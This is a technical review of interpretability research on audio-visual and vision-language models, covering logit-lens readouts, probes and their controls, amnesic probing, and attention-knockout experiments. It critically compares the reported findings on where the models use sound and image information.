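*AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to sound, following four attributes with 500 recordings each: a speaker's gender, language and emotion, and the animal making a sound. The prompts ended with a phrase such as "The speaker's gender is", and the researchers examined the last token, "is", because the next word should be the answer. They tested DeSTA2, Qwen-Audio-Chat and Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, which each have 32 layers.

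Their layer-wise information score ignores the rest of the vocabulary and checks whether the correct label has the highest probability among the possible labels:

I(l) = (number of recordings where the correct label wins at layer l) / (number of recordings)

With five emotions, guessing would score 0.2. To summarise the curve as one number, they calculated a critical layer:

s(l) = max(0, I(l) − 1.2 / K)

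critical layer = Σ s(l) × l / Σ s(l)

K is the number of labels, so a layer counts only if its score is at least 20% above chance. For example, suppose the only layers above the threshold of 0.24 for emotion are layer 30, with a score of 0.34, and layer 32, with 0.64. Their weights are 0.1 and 0.4, and the critical layer is 31.6.

Across the three models, the critical layer was 24–26 for gender, 26–29 for language, 28–29 for animals and 29–31 for emotion, all in roughly the last quarter of the stack. Yang, Wang and colleagues found a similar delay in Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. Their probes located a speaker's intent in layers 7–14, and they used the logit lens to check whether a layer's top three words included the model's final prediction. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the middle layers included it for about 40% of commands, and the share rose further from layer 21 of 28. In Kimi-Audio, the share was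 zero until layer 19. A late critical layer may therefore show when the answer becomes the likely next word, long after the model has the information.

*AudioLens* reports that models tend to be more accurate on attributes with earlier critical layers, possibly because more layers remain to refine the answer. The correlation was −0.75 in DeSTA2. In the other two models it was weaker and not statistically significant until the researchers left out gender. Part of the correlation may come from how the critical layer is calculated, because when a model recognises an attribute well, more layers pass the threshold, including earlier ones, which lowers the average.

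The paper also separates recordings that the model labelled correctly from those it got wrong. The score generally rose with depth in the first group, but peaked and then fell sharply in the second. Because the final layer decides which group a recording belongs to, its score must be 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. Only a peak well above chance would show that the model had the right answer in an earlier layer and then lost it.

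A small intervention gives better evidence that useful information was lost. The researchers found the layer where recordings with wrong answers had the highest information score. On other recordings, they added that layer's last-token vector to the one five layers later. With the best of several strengths, this improved DeSTA2's accuracy on animal sounds by 16.3% in relative terms, from a baseline of only about 19% with nine possible animals. It also worked better than using a random layer.

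### Changing the sound and keeping the text

The word "lion" may rank high at an audio token because of the sound, or because the lens ranks that word high whatever the input. Fan and colleagues separated these possibilities by swapping the waveform. They gave Qwen3-Omni the same question and four answer options with the original clip, a mismatched clip from the same category, or silence. The set contained 140 clips of speech and other sounds.

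At each audio token and layer, they found the rank of each option's first vocabulary entry. The readout's answer was the option with the best rank at any audio token and layer within a band of layers. Correct answers were unevenly spread over the four option positions, so they used balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 25%. They took the band borders in advance from Gurnee and colleagues' work, which kept them from choosing borders that suited their data.

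| Band | Original clip | Silence | Mismatched clip | Original minus silence | Original minus mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (sensory) | 41.0% | 38.0% | 31.8% | +3.0 | +9.2 |
| Middle (workspace, layers 17–38) | 40.0% | 21.8% | 32.2% | +18.2 | +7.8 |
| Late (motor) | 48.9% | 34.7% | 26.3% | +14.2 | +22.6 |

The gap over silence was significant in the middle (p < 0.001) and late (p = 0.0015) bands, but not in the early band (p = 0.78). Fan and colleagues conclude that the sound's contribution is easiest to separate from a text-based guess in the middle layers.

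However, the gap grew from the early to the middle band because accuracy with silence fell by 16 points, while accuracy with the original clip barely changed. Audio tokens come before the question and can't attend to the options, so the 38% for silence in the early band probably doesn't reflect the printed text. More likely, the lens ranks some words highly regardless of the input, and those words happened to be correct more often than chance.

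Silence also produces fewer audio tokens, which gives every option fewer chances at a good rank. The mismatched clips avoid this problem because they average 43.6 audio tokens, close to the originals' 47.9. Compared with the mismatched clips, the original clip's advantage was similar in the early and middle bands and almost three times as large in the late band. The middle band therefore stands out only in the comparison with silence, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the signal keeps getting stronger toward the output.

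They also compared the original clips with silence at each of 49 depths, counting the input to the first layer. The difference became significant at about 12% depth, or around layer 6. It was significant at 37 depths in all: 9 of the 17 early ones, 18 of the 22 middle ones and all 10 late ones. The onset is where the logit lens can first detect the answer in this sample. The lens performs poorly in early layers, so the information could have been there sooner.

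On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the gap over silence was again small in the early band and large in the middle band (p < 0.001). The pattern is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one model, although both models come from the Qwen family.

The paper's most striking examples are individual clips that the researchers selected. For one clip, the question was which president had been forced to resign. The model's transcript was garbled, but at neighbouring audio tokens "water" and "gate" ranked first, along with "scandal", "president" and "Nixon". Fan and colleagues interpret this as a chain of inference from the Watergate scandal to Nixon. They note that a failed transcript doesn't prove nobody spoke those words. In a clip about the Kennedy assassination, the model did transcribe "assassination", so they don't count that word as inferred.

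A further check used ten clips and ten unrelated words, such as "banana" and "umbrella". In the middle band, the correct concept appeared in 1% to 34% of the combinations of layer and audio token, while the unrelated words appeared in 0.12%. The one exception was "trumpet" in a clip of a cracking whip, at 1.3%, perhaps because the sounds are alike. The examples are therefore unlikely to be random words, but the check doesn't show how often such clear examples occur.

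Over the 140 clips, the median rank of the correct answer was 2,297 out of 152,064 with the original sound, 5,040 with a mismatched clip and 26,241 with silence. The sound clearly affected the rank, but for a typical clip the correct answer was still far from the top. In another count of 948 clips, 38.5% of the top-ranked words were Chinese, even though the inputs were English. The Chinese word for "music" ranked first at least once in 30% of music clips and in 6% of the others, so its appearance depends on the sound, not only on a general preference for Chinese words.

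Fan and colleagues tested separately whether the model uses this content, by patching activations and deleting layers.

### Audio words in the last five layers

In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to videos with sound. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which has 36 layers. Half of their 500 videos kept the original soundtrack, and the other half had a soundtrack that viewers would not expect from the picture, such as a man talking over running water while a bird sits on a wire. They asked the model to describe what it saw and heard.

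They took the highest-ranked word in each layer at every audio token. Words for the sound emerged mainly in the last five layers. Words for sources, such as "drill", "engine" and "horse", appeared more consistently than words for actions, such as "drilling", and descriptions such as "light music" were rare.

Selvakumar and colleagues then used another language model, Qwen3-32B, to score how well these words covered the sounds in a human-written caption. The words scored 61.4% on this measure, which they call latent audio understanding. The model's own descriptions scored 23% for audio on the mismatched videos, compared with 60% on ordinary videos. The correct sounds could appear among the intermediate words even when the description left them out. Two other models showed the same pattern on mismatched videos. MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 75.4% for latent understanding and 22.1% for its descriptions,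 and VideoLLaMA 2.1 scored 59.9% and 34.1%.

The mismatched soundtracks rule out the explanation that the model guessed the sounds from the picture, since the picture offered few clues to them. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The judge lowered a description's score for invented sounds, while the score for intermediate words measures only recall, the share of real sounds they cover. A long list of words can cover more sounds by chance, and wrong words don't lower its score. Human ratings agreed well with the judge on descriptions (a correlation of 0.82), but that check didn't include word lists. Scoring each clip's words against another clip's caption would show how much of the 61.4% is due to chance. The gap is probably real, given its size in three models, but 38 points may overstate it.

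### Middle layers or final layers

| | Fan and colleagues | Selvakumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Qwen3-Omni-30B, 48 layers | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, 36 layers |
| Input | Sound and a four-option question | Video, sound and a request for a description |
| Readout | Best rank of each option anywhere in a band | Top word at each audio token and layer |
| Control | Same text with another clip or silence | Soundtrack that doesn't match the video |
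| Main location | 35–80% depth | Last five layers (from about 86% depth) |

The scoring rule probably accounts for most of the disagreement. Fan and colleagues count the highest-ranked of the four options as the answer, even if it is only at rank 2,000. The correct answer's median rank was 2,297, so a rule that counts only the top word would miss most of the signal they detect.

Speech results fit this explanation. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) checked whether the top word at each position appeared in the transcript. In Ultravox, 34% did at layer 31, and in Qwen2-Audio the share peaked at 23% at layer 28. A strict rule therefore points to late layers in these models too.

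The choice of control matters almost as much. Fan and colleagues chose the middle layers based on their comparison with silence, but their comparison with mismatched clips would have pointed to the late layers. On the mismatched-clip measure, the two studies mostly agree that audio content is easiest to express as words near the output and that a weaker form of it is detectable much earlier.

Differences between the models can't be ruled out, but they probably matter less, because the middle-layer signal also appeared in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a larger version of the model Selvakumar and colleagues used. In Fan and colleagues' selected clips, words such as "lions" and "kidney" ranked first between 35% and 40% depth, so even a top-word rule would have found them there. Such clips may be rare, and in the clips the researchers examined, only 4–30% of audio tokens carried the concept, so someone looking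 over all the tokens could easily miss it. The smaller model may also form these words later, or the video may interfere. Applying both scoring rules to the same clips in one model would separate these explanations.

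## Information that a probe finds and the model does not use

In videos with mismatched soundtracks, Selvakumar and colleagues found 61.4% of the sounds in a model's intermediate words but only 23% in its descriptions. Probes show similar gaps. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, including happy, sad and whispered. In Qwen2-Audio, linear probes identified the style of unfamiliar speakers with 78–80% accuracy at every layer of the language model. When asked to describe the tone, the model was right only 19.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

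The open-ended question may explain part of this gap, since people don't always think of whispering as a tone. But Qwen2.5-Omni got 94% of the whispered clips right, compared with 1% for Qwen2-Audio.

A researcher who had only the probe results might reason as follows:

1. A probe predicts the speaking style from layer 20 with nearly 80% accuracy.
2. The activations at layer 20 therefore represent the speaking style.
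3. Later layers read the style from the same directions in the activations as the probe does.
4. What they read affects the answer, so the model uses the speaking style at layer 20.

Probing measures only how accurately a probe predicts labels from the model's activations. High accuracy may not reflect the model's own representation, because the probe is trained on those labels and can learn a rule that the model doesn't have.

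Later layers may also use different directions from those the probe uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in the text model Gemma-2-9B. The paper split the model's activations into features and ranked them twice, by alignment with the probe and by effect on the model's answer. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

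A stronger expectation may override even information that later layers can read. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, paired ordinary images with edited ones, such as an ostrich with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 ordinary images but in only 6 of the edited ones. In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar count, a probe on the last token favoured the true count at some intermediate layer. That share would probably be lower at any single layer. The edit's effect on the probe barely predicted its effect on the model's answer in layers 12–23, and predicted it strongly only from layer 24 of 36.

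A model can have lower probe accuracy than another and still answer correctly more often. At the last layer, Koduru and colleagues' probes were less accurate on Qwen2.5-Omni (74%) than on Qwen2-Audio, but Qwen2.5-Omni answered correctly far more often (53.7%) than Qwen2-Audio did.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check on whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model or the probe's own learning. They studied ELMo, an early language model, using probes that label each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and used that label wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe should succeed only by memorising them.

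selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A more powerful probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Its high accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

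The control also changed which layer looked better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise. A different layer may therefore score highest once researchers subtract the probe's accuracy on the control.

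*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so a probe does best by memorising each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a model's representations can't help with random labels. Its probe scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was selective.

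*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes evaluating a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, rather than by its accuracy. This measure penalises memorisation because a complicated probe takes more bits to describe.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns the same random label to all activations at a given position in a chain of reasoning, to measure how well a probe could perform by detecting position alone.

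Assigning random labels is a useful control for probes of words, but not for probes of individual photographs. A word appears in both the training and test data, so a probe can memorise its random label. A photograph usually appears only once, so every probe, however powerful, would be at chance on new photographs. Researchers can instead assign random labels to something that recurs, such as a speaker or a spoken sentence. But even a highly selective probe does not show whether later layers use the information it finds.

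### Removing or adding the information

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, a text model, used a given property. It removed the property from BERT's activations and measured how well BERT still predicted words. The method trains a linear probe for the property, deletes the directions that the probe relies on, and repeats both steps on what remains until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

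One control deletes the same number of random directions, to show how much damage any deletion of that size would do. A second control gives BERT the correct labels back and retrains its output stage. If performance recovers, losing the property probably caused the damage.

Probes of BERT detected the beginnings and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common label. Yet deleting this information from BERT's final activations slightly improved word prediction, by 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing the property hurt word prediction.

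The layers where BERT used information also differed from those where probes could decode it. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing part-of-speech information hurt its predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12. Probes could recover that information accurately only towards the last layers, so the importance of layer 3 would not have been visible from probe accuracy alone.

The deletion method removed too much for some properties. To delete detailed part-of-speech labels, it removed 585 directions from vectors of 768 numbers. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment on three properties and found that, for two of them, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the property.

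Mean projection, a newer method, deletes only one direction per label, which it computes from differences between average vectors. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used it on the detailed part-of-speech labels, word prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 65%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 94%. Another method, LEACE, gave similar results. These results are much better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech.

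The data for phrase boundaries weren't available for the retest. But the original experiment deleted at most 36 directions to remove the boundary information, and deleting that many random directions barely affected BERT, so excessive deletion is unlikely to explain the result. However, nonlinear traces of the boundaries may have survived, and BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers.

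*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) tested whether four audio models could tell questions from statements and recognise emotions when the wording gave no clue. DeSTA2.5-Audio answered "statement" for every clip, although a linear probe separated questions from statements perfectly.

Peng and Nuchged found the layer where the logit lens best separated two classes. There they took the difference between the classes' average vectors and added multiples of it to the last token's vector. The answers shifted as expected in all 18 combinations of model and contrast. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry clips labelled as angry rose from 37% to 100%. Large enough multiples also changed the labels of some clips from the opposite class. Later layers can therefore use this difference, but in an ordinary run it often has too little influence to decide the answer.

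### Audio and images in a decoder trained on text

Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, offers a general explanation for these gaps. In communication theory, a mismatched decoder is a receiver designed for one kind of signal but given another. It still scores possible messages by its old rule, so it may miss information that a suitable receiver could extract. Billa argues that a language model trained mostly on text is a mismatched decoder for audio and image vectors. Its scoring rule is the probability it assigns to each next word.

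For a property S, such as a speaker's emotion, Billa defines the accessibility gap as

gap(S) = I(Z; S) − GMI(S)

Z stands for the vectors that the language model receives. The mutual information I(Z; S) is how much an ideal reader could learn about S from Z, and the generalized mutual information (GMI) is how much the model can extract with its fixed scoring rule. For example, if S is whether speech is angry or calm, both are equally common, and the vectors perfectly distinguish them, then I(Z; S) is one bit. A model that responds identically to both extracts nothing, so the gap between I(Z; S) and GMI is one bit.

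Most of Billa's evidence for this gap comes from probes trained at several points in five models, including the connector's output and the last layer. The two Prismatic models differ only in their encoders. One uses SigLIP, which was trained to match images with text, and the other uses DINOv2, which wasn't. Billa doesn't estimate the gap in bits.

| Model | Encoder | Property | Probe at connector | Probe at last layer | Mismatch score |
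|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | Whisper | Speaker | 60.5% | 55.6% | 162 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Whisper | Speaker | 96.1% | 58.9% | 19.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP | Object category | 77.0% | 80.8% | 13.4 |
| Prismatic | DINOv2 | Object category | 79.2% | 79.2% | 20.2 |
| Prismatic | SigLIP | Object category | 80.4% | 81.9% | 53.7 |

A probe at Ultravox's last layer identifies which of 40 speakers is talking with 55.6% accuracy, 22 times chance, so information about the speaker clearly survives. Billa also concludes that the model doesn't use it, partly because probe accuracy for spoken words roughly doubled between the connector and the last layer while accuracy for speakers fell. But both accuracies measure only what a probe can recover. Ultravox received no question about the speaker, so its answers couldn't show whether it can use the information.

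### Which directions help the language model

Billa then deleted directions from the connector's output. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the audio or image vectors vary along them. For each direction, Billa calculated

ρ = variance of text vectors / variance of audio or image vectors

A low ratio means the language model encountered little variation of this kind in text. Billa called directions with ρ below 0.5 modality-specific and the others text-aligned. The table shows how deleting each kind of direction changed the model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The percentages in brackets are the shares of variance deleted.

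| Model | Modality-specific deleted | Text-aligned deleted | Random deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | −0.1% (97.6%) | +1.0% (1.8%) | +0.2% (0.1%) |
| Ultravox | −1.4% (63.6%) | −0.3% (29.4%) | +0.3% (2.8%) |
| Prismatic, DINOv2 | −11.1% (71.0%) | −0.07% (29.0%) | −5.1% (39.1%) |
| Prismatic, SigLIP | −0.5% (24.6%) | −0.7% (36.2%) | −0.2% (10.6%) |

In Qwen2-Audio, five modality-specific directions held almost all the variance, yet deleting them slightly improved the model's performance. Deleting five text-aligned directions, which held only 1.8% of the variance, did more harm. The variance along a direction is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

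Billa concludes more broadly that models depend on text-aligned directions and that modality-specific ones interfere. Only Qwen2-Audio supports the first claim, because deleting text-aligned directions didn't raise the loss in the other three models. In Prismatic with DINOv2, even random deletions lowered the loss by 5.1%, so some of the 11.1% improvement may come from reducing variation in general.

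The experiment also doesn't show that the deleted directions contained the speaker's identity or emotion. Amnesic probing would check this by training new probes after the deletion. Even if a model lost all information about the speaker, it could still predict the words well.

### Training a model to report emotion

Billa's fine-tuning experiment gives more direct evidence of unused information. Ultravox classified 1,002 clips of acted speech into six emotions with 17.3% accuracy, close to chance, and usually answered "neutral". A probe at its last layer reached 55.7% accuracy.

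Billa then used a method called LoRA to train small additions to the language model's attention weights on other clips labelled with emotions. The encoder and connector stayed the same. Ultravox's accuracy rose to 61.8%, while the probe's rose only to 63.2%. Probes for the speaker and the words barely changed.

The connector's output must therefore have contained useful information about emotion that was missing from the original language model's answers. Fine-tuning made this information usable without a better encoder. However, the experiment doesn't locate the problem in particular layers, and the new weights may use different directions from those the original probe found.

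It also doesn't establish that the training objective was decisive. Billa writes that training with a text objective brought no such improvement, but the paper reports results only for the original model and the one trained on emotions. Some of the gain could therefore come from practice with the recordings or the required answer format. The paper also doesn't say whether the training and test clips used different speakers, so familiar voices may have helped.

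### A bound too loose to predict the loss

Billa's theory limits how far GMI can change when a model receives audio or images instead of text:

|GMI(text) − GMI(audio or image)| ≤ (1 + e^(L × D)) × L × W

L is the model's sensitivity, meaning how much a word's log-probability can change when the vectors move by one unit. D is the width of the region the vectors occupy. W is the distance between the text vectors and the audio or image vectors. The mismatch score in the first table is L × W.

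The exponential makes this bound enormous. L × D ranges from about 10 to 150, and e^150 has 66 digits. A tighter version reduces the first factor to between about 20 and 1,100. Even for LLaVA, which has the lowest mismatch score, the bound is then at least 20 × 13.4 = 268. But with LLaVA's vocabulary of 32,000 entries, the log-probabilities in the formula can vary by only about 10. The bound therefore seems uninformative for both speech and images, although Billa acknowledges only that it is loose for speech and considers it informative for images.

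The formula for GMI is also flawed as printed. It compares the correct word's score under the actual vector with its average score under alternative vectors, but it draws these alternatives only from inputs with the same prompt and correct word. The result can then never be above zero, because the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average. A usable measure would also need alternatives from inputs with other correct words.

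Billa suggests using the mismatch score just to rank models by how much information they lose, but the results don't follow that ranking. Ultravox has by far the highest score, yet its probe accuracy for speakers fell by only 8% in relative terms. Qwen2-Audio's fell by 39% with a much lower score. (The paper's discussion attributes the 39% to Ultravox, contradicting its own tables.)

### When a probe finds nothing

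A probe can also score at chance on information that the model can use, although Elazar and colleagues write otherwise. A linear probe can miss information that depends on a combination of directions, and any probe can miss information at tokens it doesn't receive.

In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-VL-4B's own answers about 570 visual attributes with linear probes applied to the average of an object's image tokens. For the five attributes with the largest gaps, the model was at least 93% accurate, while no linear probe exceeded 67%. For "laughing", the model scored 95% and a trained probe scored 61%.

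Three of the five attributes concern a small part of a person, such as the hair or face, so averaging may have hidden the relevant details. The probes also had few training images. The model's correct answers show that the information was in the image tokens, though the probes barely detected it.

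## Blocking attention between image, sound and text

Attention knockout tests whether a model uses information, which a probe can't show. If blocking the question tokens from attending to the image makes the answer "dog" much less likely, the model was relying on information that passed from the image to those tokens.

### How a knockout works

A knockout adds entries to the mask that keeps positions from attending to later ones. Attention weights come from

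A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M)

where Q and K contain the queries and keys, d is the length of each query, and M is the mask. The researcher chooses source positions S, such as the image tokens, target positions T, such as the question tokens, and some layers. At those layers,

M(t, s) = −∞ for every t in T and s in S

so the targets give the sources a weight of zero. All other connections stay open, including those between the same tokens at other layers.

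Many studies report the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer:

Δp = (p_knockout − p_original) / p_original

If a knockout lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.8 to 0.6, Δp is −25%. The model would still answer "dog", so a large drop doesn't always mean a wrong answer.

Attention weights have to add up to one, so blocking some tokens raises the weights of the rest. *WISH* (2026) derives the exact change for each remaining token k:

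A′(k) = A(k) / (1 − total weight of the blocked tokens)

Suppose the word "collar" gives 40% of its attention to the image, 50% to the system instructions and 10% to other words in the question. Blocking the image raises the instructions' share to 83% and the other words' share to 17%. The knockout therefore removes the image's content and increases the influence of everything else, and either change could lower the probability of the answer.

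Blocking a single layer often has little effect, because the targets can collect the same information one layer earlier or later. Researchers therefore block several neighbouring layers at once, move this window up the stack one layer at a time, and plot the effect against the window's position. Suharitdamrong and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 11 layers in the 36-layer Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. They chose seven because windows of one or three layers gave small, noisy drops, while a window of 11 was too wide to locate the effect precisely.

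A nine-layer window centred on layer 10 covers layers 6–14, so a drop plotted at layer 10 could come from any of them. Some studies label a window by its first layer instead of its centre.

Another design blocks attention at every layer from a chosen one upward. *ModaLens* (2026) used both designs on medical questions that came with an image and a written report, to see whether the report made the model less sensitive to the image. With the report blocked at any one layer, swapping the image changed the answer in at most 2.5% of cases. This rose to 7.75% when the report was blocked from the first layer up, and to 12% when it was left out. Small effects at single layers can therefore add up to a larger one. Blocking the report from the first layer up still had less effect than leaving it out, partly because the answer position could still attend to it.

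### From the image to the question to the answer

Zhang and colleagues adapted attention knockout from work on text models to trace image information through four LLaVA models. They used six types of question about photographs, such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", with an average of about 920 questions per type. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly. Their main results come from the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, where they blocked attention in a window of nine layers at a time.

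Stopping the last token from attending to the image made almost no difference at any depth. Stopping it from attending to the question lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30% for one question type. The drops were mainly in the middle layers, although the paper's abstract places this step in the "higher layers". The image therefore affects the answer mostly through the question tokens.

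Blocking the question tokens from attending to the image lowered the probability at two depths. In windows centred on roughly layers 0–4, it fell by about 60% on average. Near layer 10, it fell by about 21% for four of the question types, and by less for questions that required comparing objects or combining conditions.

To see what the question tokens were receiving, Zhang and colleagues separated the patches showing objects named in the question from the rest of the image. The rest of the image accounted for most of the first drop, and the named objects for most of the second. They concluded that the lower layers pass on general information about the whole image, and the middle layers the details needed to answer the question.

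The two drops are good evidence of two periods of transfer in these models, but the evidence that the first transfer is "general" is weaker. There may be more patches outside the relevant objects than inside them, and the encoder has already mixed information about those objects into the outside patches. Blocking equal numbers of patches from each group would test whether the difference in number matters. The first transfer may also span fewer layers than it appears to. The nine-layer windows centred on layers 0–4 are exactly those that include layer 0, so that layer alone could be responsible for the first drop.

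A drop that large is surprising, because the question tokens can still attend to the image in every layer above the window. Perhaps early information about the scene helps them attend to the right patches later. Or the knockout may leave them in an unusual state that disrupts later processing. Only the first explanation would make layers 0–4 a normal stage in understanding the image.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the last token and found that the model had the right word well before capitalising it. The lower-case answer rose to a probability of 20–70% around the middle layers, then gave way to the capitalised form after about layer 20.

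In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined which question tokens matter most. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B videos with two descriptions in Italian, one of them slightly wrong, such as a girl walking on a path instead of a carpet. The visual information entered mainly at the tokens of the two descriptions. However, they blocked attention in all layers at once and used the logit lens to produce their layer-by-layer curves, so the curves show where the effect of the block becomes readable, not the layers at which the information moved.

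### Direct and indirect routes for sound

Transcribing a recording requires all its words in order, while a multiple-choice question about it requires one letter. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct or Mediated?*, tested whether sound takes the same route in both tasks. They used four audio models: Audio-Flamingo-Next, MiMo-Audio, Step-Audio-R1 and Qwen3-Omni. In separate runs, they blocked three connections, five layers at a time:

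- Prompt tokens attending to audio tokens.
- Answer tokens, which the model generates, attending to audio tokens.
- Answer tokens attending to prompt tokens.

In transcription, the share of wrong words generally rose most when answer tokens couldn't attend directly to the audio, although blocking the prompt also had a pronounced effect in Step-Audio-R1. On multiple-choice questions, blocking the indirect route through the prompt reduced accuracy more than blocking the direct connection. The step from audio to prompt tended to matter in earlier layers and the step from prompt to answer in later ones, though the depths varied a lot between models.

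The difference may come from how much information the prompt tokens have to store. A short instruction to transcribe has few tokens in which to store several sentences, so the model probably attends to the recording again for each new word. A single fact about a sound fits more easily into the prompt tokens.

The effect sizes can't be compared across tasks because the tasks used different recordings and measures, and a transcript gives the model many more chances to make a mistake than a single-letter answer does. The order of importance within each task is stronger evidence. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues add that a small effect doesn't prove that a connection carries no information, and that blocking attention raises the remaining attention weights, so the effects can't be strictly localised to particular layers.

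They then joined two clips into one recording. Transcription got only slightly worse, and the word error rate rose by at most 1.3 percentage points. But three of the models, which had recognised single sounds with 85–98% accuracy, answered only 35–67% of questions about the joined clips correctly. Qwen3-Omni still answered 83–89% correctly. Some of the drop is probably due to harder questions, since the models now had to identify which sound came first or which clip contained a given sound.

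Linear probes on the prompt tokens could still identify the sounds, with 67–90% accuracy at the best layers. Separate probes for the first and second clips worked, so the tokens also contained information about the clips' order. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models fail to retrieve or use this information. The knockout experiments can't confirm that because they used ordinary recordings that the models handled reliably.

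### Two depths for the same model

Two studies used attention knockout on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and reached different conclusions about where it combines video and sound. Selvakumar and colleagues placed this in the deep layers, while Suharitdamrong and colleagues placed it much earlier and found that the model no longer needed its video and audio tokens near the top.

Selvakumar and colleagues asked the model to describe what it saw or what it heard. They blocked attention from the generated words to the video or audio tokens within a nine-layer window. Qwen3-32B then scored each description against reference captions.

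On ordinary clips, no knockout lowered the scores by more than about 10%. The picture often indicates what the sound is, so one can make up for the loss of the other. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, measured this compensation in the same model by dividing each generated word's score into contributions from the positions it attended to. When they replaced the soundtrack with silence, the audio contribution to words for sound sources, such as "baby", fell by 0.66 on average. The video contribution rose by 0.69, leaving the total almost unchanged.

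Mismatched clips make this compensation much harder. Blocking the video in these clips lowered the scores for visual descriptions gradually from about layer 15, and by about 40% in the final layers. Blocking the audio lowered the scores for sound descriptions by up to 50%, again mostly in the final layers. But blocking the video in those layers raised the sound scores by roughly 50%. Selvakumar and colleagues concluded that the two inputs meet in the deep layers, where video suppresses sound. VideoLLaMA 2.1 and MiniCPM-o 2.6 showed similar patterns, although the transfer in MiniCPM-o seemed to span more than nine layers.

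Suharitdamrong and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that require the model to find a moment in a video and identify what someone says then. One asks for the words that a man in blue speaks right before changing into a red jacket. Their seven-layer knockouts showed an indirect route much like the one in LLaVA. In the early to middle layers, video frames exchanged information with one another and, when the question required it, with the audio. The question tokens took in video and audio information in the middle layers and passed it to the last token in the late layers. Blocking the last token's direct access to video or audio had almost no effect.

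Within the question, video and audio information collected mainly at the letter of the correct option. The information reached that letter both directly and through the rest of the question, and the last token then attended to the letter.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues next blocked everything from layer 31 to the final layer, 35. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Connection blocked in layers 31–35 | Accuracy |
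|---|---|
| None | 42.24% |
| Last token to video | 42.24% |
| All text tokens to video | 42.31% |
| All text tokens to video and audio | 42.52% |

The model therefore doesn't need direct access to video or audio in these layers to answer the questions. Suharitdamrong and colleagues also conclude that no video or audio information flows there, but stable accuracy can't establish that, because information may flow without changing the letter the model chooses. The result does rule out a large contribution from this flow to accuracy on this benchmark.

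The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result:

| | Selvakumar and colleagues | Suharitdamrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Describe sights or sounds | Choose one of four options |
| Tokens losing access | Generated words | Question tokens or last input token |
| Window | 9 layers | 7 layers |
| Clips | 250 ordinary and 250 mismatched | Ordinary videos, with knockout curves from correct answers only |
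| Measure | Judge's score for the description | Probability of the answer letter |
| Main depth | Final layers | Early to middle layers, then question to last token |

The most important difference between the two studies is probably which tokens lose access. In a multiple-choice test, the model needs to generate only one letter, and by then the question tokens have collected the information it needs. A description has dozens of words, and each new word occupies a new position that has no information about the clip until it attends to a position that does. Selvakumar and colleagues block this access for generated words, while Suharitdamrong and colleagues test only the first generated word.

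The window widths explain less, but they make "final layers" ambiguous. A nine-layer window centred on layer 32 starts at layer 28, so part of the damage to descriptions could come from layers 28–30, which Suharitdamrong and colleagues did not mask in their late masking test. Only a window centred on the last layer would stay within layers 31–35.

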